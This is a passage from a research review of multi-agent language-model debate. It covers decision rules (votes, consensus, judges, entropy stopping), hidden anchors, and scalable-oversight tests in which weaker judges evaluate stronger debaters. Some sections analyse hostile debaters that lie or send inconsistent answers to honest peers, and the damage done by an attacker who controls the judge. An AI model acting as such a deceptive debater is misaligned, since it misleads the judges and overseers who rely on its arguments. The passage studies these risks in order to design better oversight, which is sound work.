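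A more direct test of the martingale is to track the average debater's accuracy from round to round, which should stay about the same. On medical questions, the average for Qwen2.5-7B was 80.2% in both the first and fifth rounds, as the theory predicts. On formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, which suggests that debaters tended to switch from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the researchers took debates on formal logic at a given point and ran the next round five times, the average changed by between half a point and about two points. The martingale describes some debates well, but not all of them.

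### What a judge or outside evidence can change

The model's central assumption is that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a sound proof and a confident guess each add 1 to the count. A judge that started with the debaters' beliefs, added up their five answers and drew its own answer as they do would be right 70% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the vote. To improve on the vote, a judge must have information the debaters lack, or be able to recognise a good argument even when it couldn't have produced one.

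Outside evidence shifts the debaters' expected belief towards the correct answer. Suppose one of the five debaters looks up the moons in a current catalogue and answers Saturn in every round. In the example with 7 and 3, the other four start with a 70% belief in Saturn, and after five rounds of reading its answer their expected belief rises to 76.0%. A hostile debater that always answers Jupiter instead lowers their expected belief in Saturn to 56.0%. If the debate continued forever, their belief in Jupiter would approach 100%, though very slowly. A vote held before any discussion limits the hostile debater to one vote, whereas each round of debate gives it another chance to influence the others.

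Choi and colleagues measured how much perfect outside knowledge would improve debate by having a program with the answer key freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy averaged 82.9% over the seven sets of questions, against 70.8% for ordinary debate. This is an upper limit, since no real system has the answer key. Their practical substitutes, which treat the majority's answer as if it were correct, reached at most 75.8% after five rounds, a little below the plain vote.

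A judge could supply part of this missing knowledge, but the theorem doesn't cover judges. Choi and colleagues study agents that all speak at once and leave debates that include a summariser for later work.

### Why similar models settle on the majority

In the fair-game model, the first majority influences agents only through its share of the count. Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), describe agents that the majority affects much more strongly. They assume that a model infers an underlying idea, called a concept, from the question and the responses it reads, then writes an answer that fits the concept. Each response multiplies a concept's weight by the probability that the concept would produce that response.

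Suppose that the moon question alone makes a debater favour "the current count" over "the count in early 2023" by eight to one, and that each answer of "Jupiter" from another debater is twice as likely under the older count. One such answer reduces the odds to four to one, three make them even, and five make them four to one in favour of the older count. This would be sensible if the five answers came from separate investigations, but if they all repeat the same news report, the debater is counting one piece of evidence five times.

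Estornell and Liu prove three results about such agents:

- If all the agents are copies of one model, the probability that a further round changes their most likely concept approaches zero as the number of agents grows.
- As the number of similar responses grows, the concept behind them comes to determine the next answer, and both the other responses and the question itself lose their influence.
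- If some agents share a misconception, meaning that they usually find the same wrong concept more convincing than the right one, average accuracy falls as the number of those agents rises.

The first two results describe what happens as the numbers grow without limit, so they don't give the probability that five debaters will get stuck. They do explain why adding copies of the same model is a poor remedy for agreement on a wrong answer. Using different models may not help much either, because models from different companies learn from overlapping data and can pick up the same misconceptions.

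The researchers also tested whether a model follows the majority. They showed it eleven prepared responses to a question, with a chosen number supporting a randomly selected answer. The model was more likely to repeat that answer when more responses supported it, although the answer's popularity was no evidence that it was right, since it had been picked at random. In a separate test, debate improved accuracy less when the first answers were more alike, on three of four sets of questions.

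### When a group leaves the range of its first opinions

Both of these models assume that peers shift a debater's beliefs. Older models of human opinion make a similar assumption. In the DeGroot model, each person moves part of the way towards the average opinion of their neighbours. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards the person's own first opinion. Each new opinion is therefore an average of earlier ones and can't lie outside their range, which is easy to test. If three debaters begin with beliefs of 40%, 50% and 60% in the right answer, none of them can reach 61% under either the DeGroot or the Friedkin–Johnsen model.

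In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found that language models often break this limit. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, stated a probability for each of their top candidates, and revised their answers over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. In one run, belief in the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 60% to 93%, above every agent's starting value. Across 30 runs per model, belief in the correct diagnosis moved more than ten percentage points outside the starting range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 70B, 23% with Qwen3-32B and 27% with gpt-oss-20b.

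They explain this with a hidden anchor, a fixed opinion that keeps pulling an agent whatever its neighbours write. If *x* is the agent's present belief, *y* its neighbour's and *b* the anchor, the next belief is

*x* − α(*x* − *y*) − β(*x* − *b*)

where α and β set the strength of the two pulls. The agent's first answer may lie far from its anchor, and further rounds then draw it there. Under this account, a debate can bring out a view that the model already had, without anyone having found a new argument.

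The evidence for anchors is strong for only one of the three models. Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from some runs and used them to predict other runs. For Llama, the anchors accounted for 44% of the variation in the agents' movements, while the averaging models accounted for about 5%. For Qwen the anchors did no better than averaging, and for gpt-oss they did much worse. Answers can also leave the starting range without an anchor, because models word and score their answers a little differently each time, and 15 later answers are more likely to include an extreme value than three first ones. With a margin of two points instead of ten, all three models left the range in about three quarters of runs.

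Llama's beliefs moved the most, but its groups ended on the right diagnosis in only 43% of runs, against 57% for each of the other models. These results come from ten cases in one task, but they give a judge a reason not to treat rising confidence during a debate as a sign that the group is approaching the truth.

### Agreement when some participants lie

The models so far assume that every debater sees the same set of answers from the peers it reads. A Byzantine agent can give its peers different answers, so that honest debaters count different votes. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), worked out when honest participants can overcome this. They imagine a commander who sends an order to several lieutenants, any of whom may be traitors, as may the commander. A solution has to meet two conditions:

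1. All loyal lieutenants follow the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they follow the order that the commander sent.

In a debate, each debater takes a turn as commander and sends out its answer. The conditions then ensure that all honest debaters hold the same list of answers and that it records every honest debater's answer correctly.

Three participants can't achieve this if one of them is a traitor and the messages carry no signatures. Suppose Alice tells Bob "Saturn", and Carol tells Bob that Alice told her "Jupiter". Bob can't tell whether Carol is lying or Alice sent two different messages. He has to accept Saturn, because Alice may be honest. But if Alice is the traitor, Carol has to accept Jupiter for the same reason, and the two honest participants end up with different answers.

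A fourth participant solves the problem. After Alice sends her answer, the other three tell one another what they received, and each takes the majority. If Alice is honest, one liar among the three can't outvote the two true reports. If Alice is the traitor, the other three are honest, so they all compare the same reports and reach the same result. In general, tolerating *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 participants. Five debaters can therefore tolerate only one traitor, and tolerating two would take seven debaters. Settling for approximate agreement doesn't lower the requirement.

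The protection requires more messages. With five debaters, Alice sends her answer to the other four, and each of them forwards it to the remaining three, for a total of 16 messages. Doing this for all five answers takes 80 messages, compared with 20 for a plain exchange.

**The procedure guarantees agreement but not a correct answer.** Suppose that one of the five debaters is hostile and the other four are each right 70% of the time. Even if the procedure works perfectly and all four honest debaters see the same five votes, the majority is right only 65.2% of the time, as in the table above. Lamport and colleagues are clear about this limit. They want to prevent a few traitors from forcing a bad plan, but they don't define a bad plan. They argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither plan is clearly bad. That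 may be reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat. It doesn't carry over to a question with a right answer, since two traitors voting for Jupiter can create a tie even when the honest debaters favor Saturn three to one.

"Honest" also means something different for language models. In the classical theory, which was written for computers, working machines given the same input produce the same output. Honest language models given the same input can disagree, and they don't follow an agreement procedure just because a prompt asks them to agree. In simulations by Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (*Can AI Agents Agree?*, 2026), groups of models often failed to settle on a common number even when none was hostile.

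Unforgeable signatures make the problem much easier. If Alice signs both "Saturn" and "Jupiter", Bob and Carol can compare the two messages and know that she is the traitor. With signatures, a solution exists for any number of traitors, as long as the honest participants can reach one another without going through a traitor. A star-shaped debate with a hostile centre doesn't meet that requirement. The centre can't forge a signed answer, but it can refuse to pass it on, and the honest debaters have no other route. Many debate systems avoid inconsistent messages by having one program show every debater the same transcript, so the guarantee depends on that program.

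### What debate can promise a limited judge

Irving and colleagues supported their 2018 proposal with a theorem about how much a weak judge can learn from two debaters. The theorem uses complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

The judge's computing time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, the judge can answer questions in the class P. If one adviser gives it evidence to check, it can confirm answers to questions in NP, such as whether a large puzzle has a solution. With two opposed debaters who both play optimally, it can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computation takes. Researchers widely believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

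A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose each player has ten legal moves at every turn, and a judge must decide whether the first player can force a win within twenty moves. There are 10²⁰ possible games, too many for the judge to read. A single adviser can't prove that a forced win exists by showing one game that the first player wins, because the second player might have moved differently. In a debate, Alice claims that a forced win exists and plays the first side, while Bob denies it and plays the second. The judge reads only their twenty moves and checks who won. With optimal play, the debater who told the truth wins, because Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob tries if her claim is true, and Bob has a way to stop her if it is false.

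This guarantee tolerates a hostile debater better than a vote does. A liar in a group of five takes away one vote, but the judge in a debate expects one side to be wrong and needs only one honest debater. The guarantee also has three conditions. The judge must read the final position correctly and rule honestly, so an attacker who controls the judge does as much damage as before. The debaters must have opposed interests, because two debaters who both benefit from the same false answer have no reason to expose each other. And the honest debater must find the best moves.

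Optimal play is the most demanding of these assumptions. Finding Alice's winning reply may require searching the same enormous set of games that the judge couldn't search. If she misses it, she loses even though her claim is true. Arguments in words have the same weakness. Suppose Bob presents a hundred-step proof with one mistake in it, and Alice knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake. The judge has time to check only one step. An optimal debater would point to the faulty step, but Alice has to guess, with a one in a hundred chance of choosing it.

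## Controlled comparisons of votes, consensus and judges when all agents are honest

Theory alone can't settle which decision rule works best with real models, so researchers have compared the rules directly.

### Votes against consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues tested their seven decision rules on six sets of questions. In each debate, three agents built on Llama 3 8B received expert personas suited to the question. Under the three consensus rules, the agents spoke in turn, and each said whether it agreed with the previous message. Under the four voting rules, the agents talked for three rounds, then each wrote a final answer and voted.

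Three of the question sets test knowledge. MMLU covers 57 subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version, and GPQA has science questions that are hard to look up. The other three test reasoning. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, MuSR consists of murder mysteries, and SQuAD 2.0 has questions about passages that may not contain the answer.

Consensus did better than voting on the knowledge questions, by an average of 2.8 percentage points, but voting did better on the reasoning questions, by 13.2 points. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus catches factual errors because several agents have to check the same statement, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning until the end. Most of the pattern disappeared when they repeated the experiment with the larger Llama 3 70B.

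| Questions | 8B, single model | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, single model | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
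| MuSR | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

The single model reasons step by step before answering. SQuAD scores measure word overlap with the reference answer. The voting averages exclude approval voting, one of the four voting methods, for reasons given below.

The murder mysteries account for two thirds of voting's advantage on reasoning. The small model failed to follow the prompt on these questions when it answered alone or under a consensus rule. With the large model, which did follow the prompt, consensus beat voting by 1.3 points. On knowledge questions, the average advantage of consensus shrank from 2.8 points to 0.7.

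The gap on SQuAD persisted after the change of model, at about 13 points. Voting did better than consensus when the passage contained the answer and worse when it didn't. On those unanswerable questions, stricter consensus rules did better than looser ones. Groups that have to agree may settle more readily on the response that the passage doesn't contain the answer, which would explain this pattern. That caution is useful when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

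Approval voting, which lets each agent vote for as many answers as it likes, often failed to produce a winner because the agents approved of almost every answer. On MMLU, 59% of these debates reached the five-round limit without a winner, and the program then took the first agent's answer. The three voting methods that made agents choose one answer, rank the answers or divide a fixed number of points among them rarely had this problem.

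Consensus was also faster, averaging 1.42 rounds against 3.38 for voting. Much of the difference arose because agents could not vote before the end of the third round. On MMLU, 99.3% of simple votes then produced a winner at the first attempt. Still, the agents agreed readily under consensus. Even when the rule required unanimity, 59.5% of the MMLU debates ended in the first round, with later speakers endorsing an early draft almost at once.

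### Independent drafts, more agents and second thoughts

Kaesberg and colleagues tried several ways to make the agents less agreeable, all on StrategyQA. Having each agent write its own draft before reading the others' raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. They also tried stopping all messages between agents and showing them only one another's solutions from the previous round. This raised accuracy by 7.4 points, but it works only with votes.

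They attribute these gains to more varied answers, but variety alone doesn't explain them. Prompting agents to be critical produced answers as varied as the second method's but added only 1.1 points. When agents could share their reasoning but not their answers, the final answers became more alike and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Working independently at the start seems to help more than being told to disagree later.

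Accuracy on StrategyQA also rose slightly when the researchers increased the number of agents from one to ten. It fell slightly when they increased the number of discussion rounds before the vote from one to ten, apart from an unexplained jump at the tenth round. This roughly matches the fair-game model, in which only the vote adds accuracy.

A further experiment let the agents contest the group's answer after the debate, but they were a weak check on their own decision when they could see the transcript. They objected to 99% of the irrelevant answers and 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers had slipped in from elsewhere. They objected less to their own group's answer when they could see the discussion that led to it, and on StrategyQA the rate of objection fell by 60%. The objections didn't improve the results. The replacement answers made things worse in about 3% of cases on the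 two sets of reasoning questions and made little difference on the two sets of knowledge questions. Adding text from Wikipedia didn't change this.

### Five rules applied to the same debates

Two debates on the same question can go differently by chance, even with the same models and prompts. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* removes much of this noise by applying its decision rules to the same debates. Groups of three, five or seven agents debated for at most five rounds. The agents answered in turn, each giving an argument of up to five sentences and a confidence score from 1 to 5. Each group was made up of either copies of one model (Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B or GPT-5-mini) or a mixture of the first three. The groups answered 100 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, StrategyQA, and CUAD, which contains yes-or-no questions about contracts.

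Three of the rules are simple. One ends the debate at the first majority, another waits for unanimity, and a third runs all five rounds and picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The fourth rule uses entropy, a measure of how scattered the answers are:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of agents that support answer *i*. If everyone agrees, *H* is zero. The debate ends when *H* falls below a threshold, and the answer with the most support wins. The threshold is

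θ = *H*ₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *n* is the number of agents and *H*ₘₐₓ is the entropy when every option has equal support, which is 2 for a question with four options. The researchers set *k* to 0.14 because this value gave the best accuracy on a separate set of 100 MMLU questions.

With three agents and four options, the threshold is 0.69. A split of two to one has an entropy of 0.92, so the debate continues until all three agree. With five agents, the threshold rises to 1.01, and a split of three to two ends the debate because its entropy is 0.97. A split of three, one and one has an entropy of 1.37, so the debate continues, even though the leading answer has the same three votes and a bigger lead. The rule depends on how many answers still have support and how evenly the votes are divided among them, not directly on the size of the lead.

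The entropy rule becomes very permissive on ten-option questions. If five agents split two, two and one, their entropy is 1.52, below the threshold of 1.67, so the debate can end with two answers tied for first. This helps explain why the entropy rule used less text than the majority rule on MMLU-Pro. With seven agents, it generated between 21% and 34% less text for every group except the GPT-5-mini one, where it made no difference, and accuracy was between 0.4 and 1.8 points higher. Those gains are within the usual variation between runs.

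The fifth rule brings in GPT-5-mini as a judge:

1. If all the agents agree after the first round, the debate ends without a judgment.
2. Otherwise the judge scores each agent's argument from 0 to 5 on eight criteria, such as factual grounding, logical structure and the handling of counterarguments.
3. The program averages the scores of the agents behind each answer and notes the answer with the highest average.
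4. The agents revise their arguments in a second round, and the judge scores them again.
5. If the same answer comes first both times, it wins. If not, or if there is a tie, the program falls back on the majority rule.

Because the program averages the scores for each answer, the number of supporters doesn't count. Suppose four debaters answer Jupiter to the moon question with arguments that score 30, 28, 29 and 29, and a fifth answers Saturn with an argument that scores 31. The Jupiter arguments average 29, so Saturn wins. The rule can therefore select a correct answer that only one agent gave, or a wrong answer that one agent argued fluently.

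The next table averages the published results for the four groups of five identical agents. The last column gives the number of tokens generated per question.

| Decision rule | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | CUAD | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no debate | 71.7 | 53.4 | 68.7 | 72.5 | 416 |
| First majority | 75.0 | 56.0 | 70.3 | 69.8 | 1,764 |
| Entropy | 74.7 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 1,688 |
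| Unanimity | 75.7 | 55.9 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 2,285 |
| Highest confidence | 73.9 | 55.9 | 69.8 | 69.9 | 6,824 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 77.5 | 58.0 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 2,557 |

The four rules without a judge score within two points of one another on every set of questions. Unanimity does better than the first majority on MMLU and worse on StrategyQA, by less than a point in each case. These small differences are in the same direction as the split between knowledge and reasoning that Kaesberg and colleagues found.

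The type of question mattered more than the rule. Under every rule, debate helped on multiple-choice questions but lowered accuracy by almost three points on contracts, where the three stronger models all did better alone.

### A judge that already knows the answer

The judge did best on both sets of multiple-choice questions, but much of its advantage comes from one model. Five copies of Phi-4-mini, the weakest debater, scored 60.0% on MMLU under the majority rule and 68.4% with the judge. For the other groups on MMLU, including the mixed one, the judge added 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the two sets of yes-or-no questions, its average effect was zero.

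GPT-5-mini is also much stronger than the models it judged in most of these debates. Alone, it answers 90.8% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 55.0% for Phi-4-mini. A judge with that much knowledge can recognise the right answer and give its supporters high marks, even if their arguments didn't persuade it. The experiment can't separate the effect of this knowledge from skill at weighing arguments, and the researchers attribute the gain for small models partly to the strength of the judge.

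Asking GPT-5-mini directly would have given more accurate answers than having it judge groups of five smaller models. Averaged over the four sets of questions, GPT-5-mini alone was right 83.5% of the time and generated 752 tokens per question, while the groups it judged were right about 64% of the time and generated about 2,400 tokens. The difference in price may be smaller than the difference in tokens, because text from small models is cheaper.

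The fairest test in the experiment is GPT-5-mini judging debates among five copies of itself, because the judge has no advantage in knowledge. Compared with the majority rule, the judge scored 0.2 points higher on MMLU, 0.8 higher on MMLU-Pro, 0.2 lower on StrategyQA and the same on CUAD. With 100 questions per set, differences this small could easily be chance. Measuring how much a judge can add when it knows less than the debaters would need a different kind of test.

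### Taking the mediator away

A mediator needs a different measure of success from a judge. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, agents represent lawmakers from six Swiss parties, and each agent draws on its lawmaker's record of votes and speeches. The mediator has five rounds to draft a party statement on a bill, with four drafts in each round. There is no right answer to compare the statement with, so a program sorts each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counts a faction as covered if its agents' average rating of the statement is at least 3.75 out of 5.

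One variant had no mediator. Each lawmaker's agent wrote its own draft, and the draft with the highest average rating won. In this test, coverage was lower for all three parties than it was with the mediator. This is plausible because each lawmaker's agent starts from one position, while the mediator starts from all of them.

The size of the drop is harder to interpret, since the coverage score averages over all the drafts in a round, including those the agents rejected. Without a mediator, that average includes many drafts written from a single viewpoint, and the winning draft may have been much better than the rest. Part of the drop may also reflect weaker writing, because GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the mediator's drafts, while the older GPT-4o mini wrote the lawmakers' positions and may also have written the drafts in the variant without a mediator.

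Another variant gave each faction its own mediator, and a further mediator combined their statements. Coverage rose for the Greens and the Centre party but fell for the other parties tested, so the extra layer did not consistently help.

All these scores also depend on agents judging statements as the real lawmakers would. To test this, the thesis compares the agents' ratings of party press releases with ratings based on what the same lawmakers said in parliament about the same bills. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party, so the coverage figures are more reliable for some parties than for others.

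### A moderator that pushes for agreement

Reza (2025), in *The Social Laboratory*, used a mediator in every debate and varied its instructions. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, both given the persona of a contrarian out to persuade, debated 100 topics from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The mediator was either neutral or a "consensus builder" that prompted the pair to look for common ground. After five rounds, a program measured how similar the debaters' final positions were by converting the meaning of each into a list of numbers and comparing the two lists.

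Many debates ended with similarity scores between 0.3 and 0.7 under the neutral moderator, while most scores were between 0.8 and 0.95 under the consensus builder. The debaters' self-reported confidence and mental effort hardly changed. Reza concludes that the moderator changed the outcome by structuring the conversation, without changing how the debaters reason. This conclusion relies on the models' self-reports, which may not reflect what happens inside them.

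The similarity score can also be high when two texts disagree, because texts on the same topic share many words and ideas. Reza describes a debate about film critics, from a related experiment, as polarised, with language that became more biased each round, yet its final score was 0.77. A higher score therefore shows that the texts became more alike, which could reflect real agreement or just blander wording. Since these topics have no answer key, the experiment can't show whether the moderator led the pair towards better positions.

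### Speaking order and silencing

A coordinator can also influence a debate by deciding who sees what and who may speak. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, asked three different small models to forecast how world events would affect US inflation. There were 20 events, each repeated five times, and every debate had two rounds. The debates followed one of four arrangements:

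- **Within-round:** each agent sees what others have already written in the current round.
- **Cross-round:** each agent sees only the previous round.
- **Rank-adaptive:** this works like cross-round, but a judge ranks the agents after the first round, tends to let the better ones speak earlier, and silences the lowest-ranked one.
- **No interaction:** the agents never see one another's messages.

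Zargari Marandi measured interaction by counting how often an agent named another and agreed or disagreed with it. The convergence score, from 0 to 1, measured how much the spread of the forecasts shrank between the two rounds.

| Arrangement | Replies that respond to a peer | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 32.0% | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 28.2% | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive | 25.6% | 0.647 |
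| No interaction | none possible | 0.325 |

Zargari Marandi interprets this as a trade-off between interaction and convergence, since the arrangement that converges most has the least interaction. The differences between the within-round and rank-adaptive arrangements are statistically significant on both measures. But silencing an agent may produce much of this result by itself. Suppose the forecasts in the first round are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. If the judge silences the third agent and the other two repeat their forecasts, the spread among those still speaking falls by 95%, although neither has changed its forecast. Silencing also reduces interaction, because a silenced agent can't respond to its peers.

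Agents that never interacted still scored 0.325 for convergence, because the measure counts a chance reduction in spread as convergence and any increase as zero. Ordinary debate, within rounds or across them, did not score significantly higher. So in this experiment, only the arrangement that removed an agent clearly brought the forecasts closer together.

The experiment didn't measure whether the forecasts were accurate, so it can't show whether the judge silenced the right agents. Before the main run, the judge passed all five tests of telling relevant comments from irrelevant ones, such as a remark about vacation photos, but ranking three serious forecasts is much harder.

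### Stopping when the answers settle

A coordinator can stop a debate once further rounds no longer change much, instead of waiting for agreement. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, developed such a rule for groups of seven models that evaluate other models' answers, for example by choosing the better of two responses. The group ends its debate on a question when all seven agree. If they still disagree after ten rounds, the debate ends and the majority decides.

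The stopping rule looks at many questions at once. After each round it works like this:

1. A program counts how many of the seven models are right on each question.
2. It fits a curve to these counts. The curve is a mixture of two distributions, so it can represent some questions on which the group does well and others on which it does badly.
3. It measures the largest gap between the new cumulative curve and the one from the round before, a quantity known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
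4. If the gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, the debates stop.

In the experiments, this happened after two to eight rounds. Stopping early lowered accuracy by at most 1.03 points, and usually by less than 0.7, compared with running all ten rounds.

As described, the rule needs an answer key because it counts the models that are correct, not just those that agree. A developer could use it to choose the number of rounds on test questions before running the system on new ones. A debate on a question with an unknown answer would need a different signal, such as the entropy of the answers.

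Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers. This result seems to contradict the fair-game model. They assume that the question always points an agent towards the right way of understanding it, and that at least one first answer reflects that understanding. Under these assumptions, each round of debate shifts the agents' beliefs towards the truth.

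The proof comparing debate with voting also assumes that a majority vote is about as accurate as the average voter, apart from a small error that vanishes in large groups. Condorcet's theorem contradicts this for independent voters who are right more often than not. In the experiments, a vote among seven copies of one model improved on a single answer by at most 3.1 points, probably because the copies make the same mistakes. The assumption is closer to the truth for such groups, but the proof doesn't establish that debate beats voting in general.

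Debate beat the vote in 15 of the 22 measured combinations of model and question set, lost in six and tied in one. The average gain was only 0.3 points, because two large losses on a set of sports questions offset many small gains. The strongest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gained on all six question sets, by an average of 2.1 points. Its best result was on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows an instruction, where debate raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.8%. This is some of the better evidence that discussion can improve on a vote, at least when a capable model evaluates other models' work.

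### What agreement is worth

In the same experiments, seven models debated questions from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons between responses. Their initial answers split in many different ways, but by the second round, most questions had either all seven right or all seven wrong. A coordinator that sees only the final answers can't tell these two outcomes apart, because both are unanimous, and it misses the warning contained in the first-round split.

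In the comparison of five rules, groups of five that waited for unanimity generated 37% more text than those that stopped at the first majority. Averaged over all five kinds of group and all four sets of questions, the groups that waited were 0.1 points more accurate.

On questions without a single right answer, agents can lose information as they move toward agreement. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual facts through debates about 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news topics. GPT-5 broke the background of each case into short factual statements and marked as critical those that could change someone's judgment. Each agent started with some of the facts and a yes-or-no position. After each of three rounds, a model checked which facts still appeared in the agents' messages.

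With GPT-4.1 and news topics, agents in a chain or a tree had lost about 72% of the critical facts by the third round, meaning that no agent still mentioned them. The loss was 68% when every agent could read every other. The newer models Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 lost between 22% and 38%, depending on the topics and the shape of the network, so the headline figure of 72% is the worst case.

Wan and colleagues also report scores for each agent's own share of the facts, and these fell much further, to 12% for GPT-4.1 in a chain. These scores exaggerate the loss because they divide the facts an agent kept by all the distinct facts in its original share and new message combined. An agent that starts with five facts, keeps them all and adds five from its peers scores only 50%, even though it lost nothing and gained facts, as it should in a debate. The whole-group scores avoid this problem because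 they count a fact as kept if any agent mentions it.

A fact that no agent repeats remains in the transcript, so a judge that reads the whole debate can still use it. A coordinator that reads only the last round, as the adjudicators in MADISSE do, is more likely to miss it. There is also some doubt about which facts are critical, because human annotators agreed with GPT-5's labels about 77% of the time and often disagreed with one another.

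Wan and colleagues also found that the agents' positions converged, with far less variety of opinion than in real online discussions. The final positions stayed close to those the underlying model already tended to produce. The group may be settling on a view that all its members started with, as with the hidden anchors that Pokharel and Dantu describe. For a question of policy or ethics, a list of the remaining disagreements could be more useful than a unanimous answer.

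### What the extra text buys

In the comparison of five rules, five agents that stopped at the first majority generated 4.2 times as much text as a single copy of the same model and were 1.2 points more accurate on average. They gained about three points on multiple-choice questions but lost almost three on contracts.

The gains went mostly to weaker models. On MMLU, five copies of Phi-4-mini scored 5.0 points higher than one copy, and five copies of Qwen2.5 scored 4.6 points higher than one. GPT-5-mini gained nothing on MMLU and lost 0.8 points on average over the four sets of questions, while generating 3.7 times as much text. Similarly, a single copy of Llama 3 70B that reasoned step by step beat the average debate on four of the six sets. Debate did better only on StrategyQA and, with voting, on SQuAD.

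These token counts cover only the text the agents write, not the text they read, which also grows with every round. Token use is especially high under rules that let a debate run on. Five copies of GPT-5-mini that ran all five rounds and chose an answer by stated confidence scored 83.4% on MMLU-Pro and generated 13,619 tokens per question, while one copy scored 82.8% with 979 tokens.

Mixing models didn't clearly improve accuracy. Under the majority rule, a group of five agents that combined Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 scored 76.0% on MMLU, while five copies of Qwen2.5 scored 76.2%. The weaker models may have offset any benefit from variety.

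A single answer is a weak baseline for debate, because any group that votes has several attempts at the question. A plain vote among models that don't exchange messages is a stronger one. A debate among seven models that lasts five rounds can take 35 responses, while a plain vote takes seven. With the extra responses, Hu and colleagues obtained an average gain of 0.3 points over the vote, or 2.1 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, the vote was more accurate than debate and took less computation.

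All of these experiments with answer keys use models that are now well behind the best. If the advantage of debate keeps shrinking as models improve, the figures for weak models overstate what a current system would gain on similar questions. But these questions are also becoming too easy to show much about debate, because a model that is already right nine times in ten makes few mistakes for a debate to correct. The gains on LLMBar suggest that debate is more useful in tasks where a good model still makes many mistakes and another model can point them out.

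## Tests of judges who know less than the debaters

In the comparison of five decision rules, GPT-5-mini mostly judged models that knew less than it did. Irving and colleagues, however, proposed debate for judges who know less than the debaters. To test this setup, researchers have strong models debate questions with known answers before a weaker judge, and count how often the judge is right.

These tests compare the judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy alone and after consultancy, where one strong model argues unopposed. Suppose a judge is right 50% of the time alone, 60% after consultancy and 70% after debate. Only ten points of the 20-point gain come from adding an opponent who can object, since having a knowledgeable adviser accounts for the other ten.

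How debate compares with consultancy depends on how the consultant gets its answer. In some experiments, researchers assign the consultant an answer, which is often wrong, and this makes consultancy look worse than it otherwise would. In open consultancy, the consultant defends its own answer. This is a harder baseline for debate to beat, and it is closer to how people use a model.

Debate's early successes relied on debaters having information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate outperformed consultancy. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, and the gains were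 smaller. As Elasky and colleagues point out, this suggests that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, which is easier than helping it reason.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues withheld no information from the judge, which was a weaker model from the same family as the debaters. A strong model proposed a solution, and a second copy of it, the critic, declared whether it agreed. The two then exchanged two rounds of arguments without changing sides, and the judge decided whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from example grids and produce a new grid exactly. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a companion post, added mathematics problems.

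With Claude Opus 4.6 as the proposer, a judge that called every solution correct would be right 60.8% of the time. The researchers therefore used macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Macro-F1 scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two scores, which gives that judge only 0.378 out of 1.

In the table, "answer only" means the judge saw the solution without any argument, and "one critique" means it also saw the critic's opening statement.

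| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
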